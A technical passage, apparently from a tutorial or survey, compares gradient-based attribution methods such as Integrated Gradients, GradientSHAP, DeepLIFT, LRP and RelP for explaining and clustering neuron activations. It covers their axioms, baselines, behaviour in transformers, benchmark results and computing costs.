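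Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, properties that an attribution method should have. Besides completeness, these include implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same scores) and symmetry (two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores). They claim that only path methods, which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy the axioms other than symmetry. Among these, they claim, the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

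That claim was too strong. Lundstrom and colleagues show that it rests on a cost-sharing theorem from economics that assumes the function never decreases when an input grows, a condition neural networks don't meet. A further axiom repairs the result for path methods. They also cite Lerma and Lucas, who pointed out that other single paths satisfy all the listed axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several later sets of axioms also single out the straight line, but that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

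The straight line is therefore a reasonable convention and easy to compute, but the axioms don't make its footprint the only correct account of what drove the neuron.

### GradientSHAP

Integrated Gradients compares the input with one baseline. GradientSHAP uses a set of them and replaces the evenly spaced steps with random sampling. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation of an open-source interpretability library for PyTorch, and the library's source code describe the calculation. Each sample takes five steps:

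1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the set.
2. If desired, add Gaussian noise to the input x.
3. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1, and go to the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line between them.
4. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation at that point.
5. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the input minus the baseline.

The footprint is the average over all samples. Without noise, its expected value is

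E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂a/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

This is the Integrated Gradients footprint averaged over the baselines. For the invented neuron, two equally likely baselines could be (0, 0) and (1, 0). From (0, 0), the footprint is (1, 0.5), as before. From (1, 0), x₁ moves from 1 to 2, where s is flat, so the footprint is (0, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5).

With several baselines, completeness means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the mean output over the baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the formula. In the example, the neuron's activation is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the baseline (1, 0), so the mean is 0.5. Its activation at the input is 1.5, and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which matches the sum of the scores, 0.5 + 0.5. If the analyst adds noise, the activation at the input is replaced by the average activation over the noisy copies of the input.

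These figures are expected values, and an estimate from a small sample can be far from them. In this example, a draw gives (2, 0.5) if it uses the baseline (0, 0) and lands in the first half of the path, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it gives (0, 0.5). Captum takes five samples by default, so in 24% of runs all five draws would give (0, 0.5), and the result would be the same footprint that Input×Gradient produced. With 300 samples, the typical error in the score for x₁ is about 0.05.

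Sampling error is a bigger problem for clustering than for a single heat map, because it pushes apart the footprints of instances with the same drivers. A simple check is to compute the footprints of a few instances twice, with different random samples. If the two footprints of one instance are about as far apart as those of different instances, the sample is too small.

### Expected Gradients and Shapley values

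*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) defines Expected Gradients as Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines from the dataset. The paper combines the average over baselines and the integral over the path into a single expectation, and estimates it by drawing a training example and a random α for each sample. GradientSHAP has the same expected value when it adds no noise and uses the training data as its baseline set, but it also lets the user add noise and choose the set.

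Erion and colleagues developed the method for use in training, where they penalize a network if its attributions look wrong, for instance if neighbouring pixels have very different scores. One sample per training example is enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. A footprint has no later steps to average over, so it needs many samples. Erion and colleagues drew 100 for the attribution maps they display.

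In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues use the name "Expected Gradients" differently, for random sampling along the path between two chosen inputs. With a single baseline, the expected value is the same as that of Integrated Gradients.

The "SHAP" in GradientSHAP refers to a family of methods that apply Shapley values to a model's inputs. According to Captum, the scores approximate these values under two assumptions, one of which is that the inputs are independent. A Shapley calculation mixes some values from the input with others from the baseline, and these mixtures are unrealistic when the values depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels and words in a sentence do.

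The other assumption is that the effects of the inputs add up. The invented neuron h satisfies this because it is the sum of a term for x₁ and a term for x₂, and its GradientSHAP scores equal the Shapley values despite the saturation. The minimum of two inputs does not satisfy it, and its GradientSHAP scores differ from the Shapley values, as the (1, 3) example showed. Deep networks contain many such interactions between inputs, so it is safer to read a GradientSHAP footprint as an average of Integrated Gradients footprints than as a set of Shapley values.

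### The neuron versions in Captum

Captum has versions of Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP that take a hidden neuron as their target. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* describes their settings, some of which affect a grouping analysis.

- **The neuron.** For a convolutional layer, the user gives the channel, row and column, which picks out one activation instance. It is also possible to give a range of positions, but Captum then explains the sum of their activations, which can blend two concepts in one footprint.
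- **Before or after the non-linear function.** By default, Captum explains the output of the chosen layer. Setting `attribute_to_neuron_input` to true makes it explain the layer's input instead. If the chosen layer is the ReLU, that is the pre-activation.
- **Baselines.** Neuron Integrated Gradients uses an all-zero baseline unless the user supplies another one. Neuron GradientSHAP has no default, and the documentation recommends a set of more than one.
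- **Accuracy.** Neuron Integrated Gradients takes 50 steps by default, at unevenly spaced points chosen to make the integral more accurate (Gauss–Legendre quadrature). Neuron GradientSHAP takes five samples and adds no noise.

The general version of GradientSHAP in Captum can return the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. The neuron versions can't, so the analyst has to run the network on the baselines, record the neuron's activation and calculate the gap.

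Captum also offers "neuron conductance", which is easy to confuse with these methods. It measures how much each input contributes to the model's final output through the chosen neuron. A neuron can fire strongly and have little effect on that output, so conductance doesn't measure what made the neuron fire.

Both neuron versions score the network's inputs. For text, these inputs have to be the tokens' embedding vectors, since words themselves can't be interpolated. Adding up the scores of a vector's coordinates gives one score per token.

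### Choosing a baseline

A score measures an input's contribution to the difference between two activations, so its meaning depends on the baseline. In the running example, x₁ scores 1 against (0, 0) and 0.5 against the set of two baselines. Both scores are correct. The first compares the input with one where x₁ is absent, and the second compares it with two baselines, one of which already has x₁ = 1.

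For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. A black image meets both conditions for most object classes, but not necessarily for every neuron. A neuron that detects dark scenes may fire on the black image about as strongly as on the image being explained. Because the scores add up to the difference between the two activations, they would then sum to nearly zero even if the neuron fired strongly. The analyst should check the neuron's activation on the baseline before computing any footprints.

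Another drawback of a black baseline is that pixels that are black in the input score zero, because they don't differ from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels would score zero. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists white images and the average of black and white as common alternatives. Blurred pictures and random noise are further options. Each of these also gives a score of zero to pixels that match it, so a white baseline would miss the white pixels of a swan.

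For text, the equivalent of a black image is a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding. No real token has this vector, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well, which they attribute to training tending to give unimportant words short vectors. Today's transformers complicate this because they rescale each token's vector to a standard size before processing it. Shrinking a vector to a tenth of its length barely changes the rescaled version. If the whole vector shrinks towards zero, nearly all of the change in the rescaled version happens close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps take few measurements, and the completeness check is likely to fail as a result.

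Some language models learn from text in which a special mask token replaces some of the words. This token's embedding is a natural baseline, since the model has learned to treat it as a gap. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained their model Steerling-8B this way partly for that reason. Models that learn only to predict the next token, such as GPT-2, have no such token.

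The baseline can also be a second input that differs in one chosen respect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent" to find the units that handle grammatical number. When no matching sentence is available, they use a baseline of zero. A grouping analysis usually has no matching sentences, because the strongest activations come from unrelated texts and nobody knows yet which difference is relevant.

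The baseline can also be a set of samples from the dataset, which is the usual choice for GradientSHAP. This avoids a preference for one colour, and the scores explain why the neuron fires more on this input than on a typical one. One layer back, where the pre-activation is linear, each unit's score is its activation minus its average, multiplied by the weight. A unit that is equally active on every input therefore scores zero and can't make unrelated footprints look alike. But a unit that is inactive on this input and active on most others also gets a score.

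Dataset baselines also help with the ambiguity in Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA example. If the four letters are equally common among the baselines, then at a position with an A, the scores of the four inputs add up to −0.5 for both sets of weights.

Even though the samples are realistic, the points between them and the input are not. The image halfway between two photographs looks something like a double exposure, and the neuron's slopes there may have little to do with how it behaves on real pictures. Every baseline has this problem to some degree.

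Footprints that will be grouped should all be computed with the same baseline, or the same set of baselines. Otherwise two footprints may differ because their baselines do. Repeating the clustering with a second baseline is a useful check, since groups that appear with only one of the two may be artifacts of that baseline.

### Two paths for hidden units

When the footprint covers hidden units instead of pixels or tokens, there are two ways to choose the path. The first interpolates between the baseline and the input at the network's input layer, and the hidden units take whatever values result. The second records the hidden units' values on the baseline and on the input, then interpolates linearly between them. Both methods then multiply the average slope with respect to each hidden unit by that unit's total change.

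Suppose an input x feeds a hidden unit u = ReLU(x − 1), which feeds a neuron a = s(u), with s as before. When x goes from 0 to 3, u goes from 0 to 2 and a goes from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average slope of a with respect to u | Score of u |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the hidden activations | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Path through the inputs | 2/3 | 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 |

The value of u is below 1 for half of the hidden path but for two thirds of the input path, where it doesn't reach 1 until x reaches 2. The score of 1.33 is more than the neuron's whole activation, so this version lacks completeness. The score is too high because u doesn't change until x reaches 1, but the slope during that stretch still counts towards the average. Conductance, applied to the hidden unit with this neuron as the output, corrects the error by weighting the slope at each point by how fast u is changing there, which gives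 a score of 1 in this example.

Software and papers use different paths. In Captum, Layer Integrated Gradients follows the hidden activations. Layer GradientSHAP follows the inputs and, according to Captum's code comments, multiplies by the difference in the layer's activations. Switching from one to the other therefore changes the path as well as the baselines. Arora and colleagues use the hidden path in their work on grammatical number, while the formula in *Matryoshka Attribution* follows the inputs.

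For footprints over hidden units, the hidden path is usually better because it keeps completeness and so allows the error check. However, it may pass through values that no real input would produce. Both paths give the same footprint if the target is the pre-activation and the hidden units are those directly below it, because the slope is then the same everywhere. Captum's layer methods normally explain the model's output, but the analyst can supply a modified forward function that returns the neuron's activation.

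## Where the three methods agree and where they do not

How much the choice of method matters depends on what lies between the neuron and the units in its footprint. One layer back, the methods differ only in their baselines. Further back, they can give the same input opposite signs, so that it appears to raise the activation under one method and lower it under another. Differences in size alone are often harmless, because two methods with proportional footprints lead to the same groups if an analyst scales every footprint to length 1.

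### One layer back

A pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b has the same slopes everywhere, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give input i the score wᵢxᵢ. GradientSHAP, without noise and with enough samples, gives wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the average of xᵢ over the baselines.

Every GradientSHAP footprint therefore equals the Input×Gradient footprint minus a fixed vector with entries wᵢmᵢ. This subtraction changes the cosines between footprints but not the distances, so an algorithm that uses straight-line distances on unscaled footprints returns the same groups for both methods.

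For example, take a neuron with weight 2 on a fur unit, 2 on a grid-line unit and 1 on a brightness unit. The brightness unit has the value 4 on every picture, and the other two average 0.2 over the baselines.

| Method | Dog, values (2, 0, 4) | Maze, values (0, 2, 4) | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, or Integrated Gradients from zero | (4, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.5 |
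| GradientSHAP | (3.6, −0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 3.6, 0) | 5.66 | −0.22 |

The baselines help here because they remove a unit that is always on. But when two unrelated pictures both lack something that is common in the dataset, the baselines make their footprints more alike, because both include a score for its absence.

### One non-linear function

Now suppose the analyst explains the activation a = g(w·x + c) instead, where g is a function such as the ReLU and c is the bias. Input×Gradient multiplies each wᵢxᵢ by the slope of g at the input. On the straight path from zero, the argument of g moves from c to w·x + c, and the average slope over that stretch is the total rise divided by the distance:

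IGᵢ = wᵢxᵢ · [g(w·x + c) − g(c)] / (w·x)

The fraction is the same for every input, so Integrated Gradients from zero is a multiple of Input×Gradient. If the multiple is positive, the two footprints are identical after scaling to length 1. In the earlier example of dogs and grids, where the neuron had a bias of −1, the indoor dog had the Input×Gradient footprint (4, 1, 0, 0, 0). Its Integrated Gradients footprint is (3.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), which adds up to the activation of 4.

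The multiple can be negative for smooth variants of the ReLU, such as GELU, which dip slightly below zero before they rise. A neuron in that dip is not firing, so this rarely affects an analysis of strong activations.

DeepLIFT's main rule, Rescale, multiplies by the fraction in the formula above, which is the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients within a single layer.

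In GradientSHAP, each baseline has its own fraction, and with a ReLU the fraction is smaller for baselines on which the neuron is inactive. The result is therefore no longer Input×Gradient minus a fixed vector, so even the distances between unscaled footprints can change. Explaining the pre-activation avoids this because the slope is then the same for every baseline.

Adding up a neuron's activations over several positions in an image also breaks the proportionality, because each position has its own multiple. Suppose the neuron with bias −1 receives the indoor dog at one position and a faint grid, with values (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), at another. The multiple is 4/5 for the dog and 1/3 for the grid.

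| Method | Dog position | Grid position | Sum | Grid's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 23% |
| Integrated Gradients | (3.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.33, 0.17, 0) | (3.2, 0.8, 0.33, 0.17, 0) | 11% |

The two sums still have a cosine of 0.99, so they disagree only mildly here. The disagreement grows when a faint pattern covers many positions, because Input×Gradient ignores how much the bias reduces each weak activation.

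### Several layers

In a network with ReLUs and no biases, the methods agree at any depth. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every unit by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off. The slopes are therefore the same at every point between zero and the input, except at zero itself, so their average equals the slope at the input. Input×Gradient then equals Integrated Gradients from zero, and its scores add up to the activation.

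Few networks meet this condition. ResNet's convolutions have no biases, but the batch normalization that follows them adds a constant with the same effect. As the input shrinks towards zero, the biases stay the same size, so some units switch on or off. Each hidden unit then has its own average slope, and one footprint is not a constant multiple of the other.

The sign of a score can even flip. Take an invented neuron two layers above its inputs, where x₁ measures fur and x₂ measures a snout:

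a = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2) + x₂

Once x₁ passes 2, a second hidden unit starts to push the activation down.

| Instance | Activation | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, (3, 1) | 4 | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Faint dog, (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |

For the clear dog, the slope for x₁ is 2 − 3 = −1, so Input×Gradient treats fur as suppressing the neuron, even though removing the fur would lower the activation from 4 to 1. The cosine similarity between the two dogs' attributions is −0.88 with Input×Gradient and 0.99 with Integrated Gradients. A clustering algorithm that used Input×Gradient would split one concept into two groups according to how strongly it appears, and an analyst could mistake the groups for two meanings.

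In a ReLU network, the missing part of an Input×Gradient footprint is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the slope of the activation with respect to its unit's pre-activation. This sum plus the scores equals the activation exactly. For the clear dog, the only bias is −2 and the slope is −3, so the sum is 6, and adding the scores of −3 and 1 gives the activation of 4. A large sum suggests that the two methods may disagree, but a small one is weaker evidence that they agree, because the contributions of different biases can cancel.

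### One backward pass with different slopes

Most of these relationships were known by 2017. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that several methods run the same backward pass but use different slopes at each non-linear function f. In the table, z is a unit's pre-activation on the input and z̄ is its pre-activation on the baseline.

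| Method | Slope used at each non-linear function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | f′(z) | the input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), basic rule | f(z) / z | the input |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | the input minus the baseline |

Integrated Gradients stands apart because it averages the gradient of the whole network instead of changing the slope at each unit.

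With a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the ordinary slope. LRP and Input×Gradient are therefore equivalent, as Shrikumar and colleagues had proved a year earlier. DeepLIFT also agrees with LRP when the baseline is zero, there are no biases and the function passes through the origin. So all four methods give the same footprint in a ReLU network without biases.

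Whether LRP agrees with the gradient methods depends on the activation function. A sigmoid is about 0.5 near z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP produced no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids, and they suspected that this ratio was the cause.

They also found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to Integrated Gradients, especially in simple models. It failed in recurrent networks, which multiply units together. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), where the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output but the DeepLIFT scores do not. Transformers also multiply units together, so this failure is relevant to them.

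A paper that uses the term "relevance" may not be using the basic LRP rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a common alternative, the αβ rule, which divides up positive and negative contributions separately. For example, if a unit without a bias receives contributions of 6 and −2, its value is 4, but the αβ rule handles the 6 and the −2 separately.

| Rule | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
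| Basic rule, same as Input×Gradient | (6, −2) | 4 |
| αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | (8, −4) | 4 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, the footprint leaves out everything that suppressed the neuron, so two concepts that differ only in their suppressors would look the same.

### Why gradients mislead in transformers

Transformers contain three operations that behave differently from a weighted sum followed by a ReLU: normalization, multiplication and attention.

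Llama language models normalize each token's vector with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so a neuron that reads only the first entry, with weight 1, has a pre-activation of 3/3.54 = 0.85.

| Method | Footprint | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | (0.54, −0.54) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, 50 even steps | (2.44, −2.44) | 0 |
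| Integrated Gradients from zero, exact integral | about (4.5, −3.6) | 0.85 |
| Input×Gradient with the divisor held constant | (0.85, 0) | 0.85 |

Multiplying the whole vector by any positive number leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the slope along the vector's own direction is zero and the Input×Gradient scores must cancel. Each score alone fairly describes the effect of a small change, since a larger second entry increases the divisor and lowers the result. But because the scores cancel, the footprint as a whole can't account for the activation.

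Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline does no better here. Its exact scores depend on the tiny constant, 0.00001, that RMSNorm adds to prevent division by zero. With 50 steps, the method misses the change near zero and returns a multiple of the Input×Gradient footprint. The two footprints would be identical after scaling to length 1, but their agreement would not be evidence that either is right.

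These results follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all inputs by any positive number t multiplies the activation by t to the power d, the Input×Gradient scores add up to d times the activation. If d is above zero, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero equals Input×Gradient divided by d. A ReLU network without biases has d = 1, and normalization has d = 0.

A product of two inputs has d = 2. Llama's MLP layers compute each hidden unit as such a product. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the unit's value is 12. Input×Gradient gives each factor a score of 12, for a total of 24, while Integrated Gradients from zero gives each a score of 6.

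Attention is a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier tokens. A softmax turns each token's match score into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The softmax saturates easily. With two tokens whose match scores are 5 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.993, and the slope of that weight is only 0.0066. Input×Gradient therefore computes a contribution of 0.03 for the score of 5, although setting that score to zero would lower the weight by 0.49. The more firmly the model attends to one token, the less Input×Gradient attributes to whatever directed its attention there.

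### How relevance-propagation rules respond

Relevance patching (RelP), by Jafari and colleagues (2025), changes the backward pass so that scores add up across these operations. Arora and colleagues, who worked on the same idea at the same time, list the changes for Llama 3:

- **Normalization:** treat the divisor as a constant, as in the last row of the table above.
- **The smooth activation function:** Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant, which amounts to LRP's ratio f(z)/z.
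- **Products:** halve the gradient, so that 3 × 4 gives each factor a score of 6.
- **Attention:** treat the attention weights as constants.

The analyst then multiplies the modified gradient by the unit's value, or by its difference from a baseline. The forward pass stays the same, so the footprint still describes the activation the model produced.

Freezing a quantity removes part of the explanation. In the RMSNorm example, removing the second entry would raise the pre-activation from 0.85 to 1.41, but the RelP footprint scores that entry zero. Freezing the attention weights has a larger effect on grouping. Suppose a neuron fires when the model copies a name from earlier in the text, and two different kinds of cue direct attention to that name. The RelP footprints would show the name in both cases but omit the cues' influence on attention, so the two cases could be grouped together.

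Other methods keep the path through the attention weights. AttnLRP propagates scores through the softmax and halves the gradient for each product inside attention. GIM computes the softmax's gradient at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights and makes the gradient less likely to vanish. At a temperature of 2, the contribution in the two-token example rises from 0.03 to about 0.18, still well below 0.49.

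### Measurements in language models

Recent experiments test how well these methods find the parts of a model that cause its output. They do not test how well the methods explain a hidden neuron's activation, so they provide only indirect evidence about footprints. Dreyer and colleagues left a comparison of attribution methods for their neuron footprints to future work.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues had each method rank a model's components by importance. They kept the top-ranked components' values from the original prompt and replaced the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt. They then scored how strongly the model still preferred the original answer, where 0 is the preference with every component replaced and 1 is the preference with none replaced. They repeated this while keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the components, and they call the area under the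 resulting curve CPR. CPR can exceed 1 because a good ranking leaves out components that work against the answer.

On Llama 3.1 8B, they used four tasks about subject–verb agreement and four about arithmetic with numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

| Components | Tasks | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | agreement | 1.10–1.26 | 1.10–1.27 | 0.21–0.23 |
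| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | arithmetic | 0.14 | 0.91–1.20 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Single MLP neurons | agreement | 1.51–1.92 | 1.60–1.94 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Single MLP neurons | arithmetic | 1.00–1.60 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.24–0.26 |

Input×Gradient almost matches Integrated Gradients on agreement, but it ranks attention heads and MLP blocks for arithmetic worse than a random ranking does. The problem appears to come from the MLP blocks. On a related set of tasks, the weak gradient methods agreed with the best-performing method about attention heads but not about MLP blocks.

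The size of the change is a plausible explanation. Replacing the output of a whole block is a large change, and a linear approximation is least reliable for large changes. Replacing one neuron is a small change, which would explain why the failure disappears in the last row of the table. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

CPR also obscures a weakness that Input×Gradient still has at the level of neurons. The kept fraction runs from 0.1% to 100% on a linear scale, so large sets of components account for most of the area. Arora and colleagues therefore added compactness, which uses a logarithmic scale and measures how often the model still prefers the right answer. On arithmetic, Integrated Gradients scores 0.49–0.55 for single neurons and Input×Gradient only 0.27–0.38. On agreement the gap is small, at 0.66–0.69 against 0.59–0.63. So Input×Gradient finds a reasonable large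 set of neurons for arithmetic but is much worse at ranking the most important ones first. This is the more worrying weakness for footprints, because the few largest scores mostly determine a footprint's direction.

The same paper compares the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, across 12 combinations of task and model. The components are again attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

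| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| RelP with attention weights not frozen | 0.85 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |

Most of the improvement comes from using slopes at points away from the input, and ten steps are enough to get it. "Expected Gradients" is again Arora and colleagues' version, which uses one random point between each prompt and its contrasting prompt. Its errors average out over many prompts, so its high score doesn't necessarily mean that a single footprint is accurate. This version also doesn't test GradientSHAP's sets of baselines.

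Of the two paths for hidden units, the table's versions of Integrated Gradients follow the one through the inputs. Conductance, which corrects that path's error, averages 0.83, while the uncorrected version with the same number of steps averages 0.82. The correction seems to make little practical difference in these models, at least for rankings.

The evidence on RelP conflicts. In their January 2026 work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues compared it with ten-step Integrated Gradients on the agreement tasks. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested them on 40 others, replacing everything else with its average value. RelP did better in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues report similar findings with a baseline of zero, which is closer to the situation in a grouping analysis,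 and call RelP the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

In the later table, RelP scores below even the five-step version of Integrated Gradients. The later paper retuned the competing methods, but that can't fully explain the result, because RelP also scores well below AttnLRP, which uses similar rules. The largest difference between those two is how they treat attention, so freezing the attention weights may be why RelP scores so much lower. RelP is still worth trying on a transformer neuron, but the evidence so far doesn't justify using it by default.

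All of these scores come from experiments that replaced the removed components with values from contrasting prompts or with average values. When Arora and colleagues set the removed components to zero instead, the gradient methods that had done well lost much of their advantage, and AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients. A footprint with a baseline of zero makes a similar comparison, so the high scores of Integrated Gradients in the tables may overstate its accuracy for such footprints.

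Completeness doesn't settle which method is right either. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that methods that are both complete and linear may do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near an input. A method is linear if the footprint of a sum of functions is the sum of their footprints. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, and the measurements above are far better than random. Still, a footprint can pass the completeness check and be wrong about the drivers.

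### Measurements in an image transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* compares attribution methods on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, using 565 test images with outlines of the labelled objects. Its main comparison includes the plain gradient, not multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The results therefore concern the gradient that all three footprint methods use. Here too, the methods explain the model's output rather than a neuron's activation.

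One measure is how much of the attribution falls on the labelled object. The other, pixel flipping, removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's output. A lower pixel-flipping value is better because it means the output fell faster.

| Method | Attribution on the object | Pixel flipping, first 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
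| The paper's own method | 0.711 | 7.48 |

Averaging gradients helps, and rules designed for a transformer's operations help more. The paper's method freezes the attention weights, as RelP does. Passing ordinary gradients through attention instead lowered its score for placing attribution on the object from 0.711 to 0.624. In language models, though, keeping the path through attention seemed to be an advantage. The two results may not conflict, because attribution on the object isn't necessarily accurate. A model may well use the background, and the method that ranks first on this measure does clearly worse than AttnLRP on pixel flipping.

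The paper also tests whether similar heat maps reflect similar calculations. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measures how similar each image's heat map stays and how much the paths behind it change. The two measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between -0.19 and 0.19. Two activation instances with similar pixel footprints may therefore have reached the neuron through different units, which is another reason to cluster footprints over the previous layer and use pixel footprints only for display.

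## What each method costs, and how to choose

Integrated Gradients did better than Input×Gradient in most of the comparisons above, but it needs tens of gradient calculations per footprint instead of one. This hardly matters for a single neuron, because 100 footprints at 50 steps each take about two minutes on one GPU. But a whole layer can take nearly three days instead of an hour.

### Passes per footprint

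Nearly all the computing time goes into forward passes, which calculate the network's values, and backward passes, which calculate gradients. One backward pass calculates the gradients for every input at once, so a footprint with 2,000 entries takes about as long to compute as one with 20.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product, one layer back | none beyond the run that records the activations | 0 |
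| Input×Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | m | m |
| GradientSHAP, n samples | n | n |

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the same counts for the three gradient methods. Each step of Integrated Gradients needs its own forward pass because the gradient depends on the network's values at that point. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, therefore counts each gradient as one forward and one backward pass. The completeness check adds two forward passes per instance, one on the input and one on the baseline.

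Measured times are roughly proportional to these counts. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a plain gradient on the image transformer ViT-B/16 took 0.02 seconds per image, and SmoothGrad, which averages 50 gradients, took 1.12 seconds. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps also needs 50 gradients, so it should take about as long as SmoothGrad.

### Step and sample counts in use

Captum defaults to 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, and Seldon's *Integrated Gradients*, for the Alibi library, and Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* list the same number. Sample counts for GradientSHAP vary more. An example in Interpreto's *Gradient SHAP*, from a library for text models, uses 20 samples, while Captum's default is 5. *XU-RS* (2026) used the largest counts here, applying Integrated Gradients to a language model with 512 points on most paths and 2,048 on a few.

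| Source | Use | Steps or samples |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, Alibi, Xplique | Integrated Gradients, default | 50 |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Integrated Gradients, usual range | 20–300 |
| Hoarau and colleagues | Integrated Gradients from hidden units to pixels | 50–300 |
| Arora and colleagues | Integrated Gradients, ranking a language model's components | 5, 10 or 30 |
| *XU-RS* | Integrated Gradients in a language model | 512 or 2,048 |
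| Captum | GradientSHAP, default | 5 |
| Interpreto | GradientSHAP, example | 20 |
| Erion and colleagues | Expected Gradients, attribution maps | 100 |

The low counts in Arora and colleagues' work are a poor guide for single footprints, because averaging over 100 to 1,000 prompts per task partly cancelled the errors.

Using too few steps can also worsen the results of methods that rely on the scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to pick important words for a detector of texts altered to fool a classifier. Going from 10 steps to 100 raised the detector's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, from 0.803 to 0.839. Most of the gain came between 25 and 50 steps. The time per text rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

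### A budget for one layer

Suppose an analyst wants to group 100 activation instances for each of 2,048 neurons, the width of the layer that O'Mahony and colleagues studied. That makes 204,800 footprints. The step and sample counts below are illustrative.

| Method | Setting | Backward passes | Time at ViT-B/16 speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | one layer back | 0 | negligible |
| Input×Gradient | one gradient | 204,800 | about 1 hour |
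| GradientSHAP | 20 samples | 4,096,000 | about 25 hours |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps | 10,240,000 | about 64 hours |

The times are rough and assume that every backward pass runs from the model's output to the pixels. GradientSHAP is faster here only because it uses 20 backward passes, while Integrated Gradients uses 50. With the same number of passes, the two methods take the same time.

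The exact product makes much larger samples practical. Bağcı and colleagues use 400,000 instances. At 50 steps each, Integrated Gradients would need 20 million backward passes for a single neuron, about twice the total for the whole layer above.

Footprints over hidden units also take up less storage than footprints over pixels. At four bytes per score, 204,800 footprints take up 1.7 gigabytes over 2,048 hidden units, but 123 gigabytes over colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. It therefore makes sense to compute pixel footprints only for the images that someone will look at.

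### Reducing the cost

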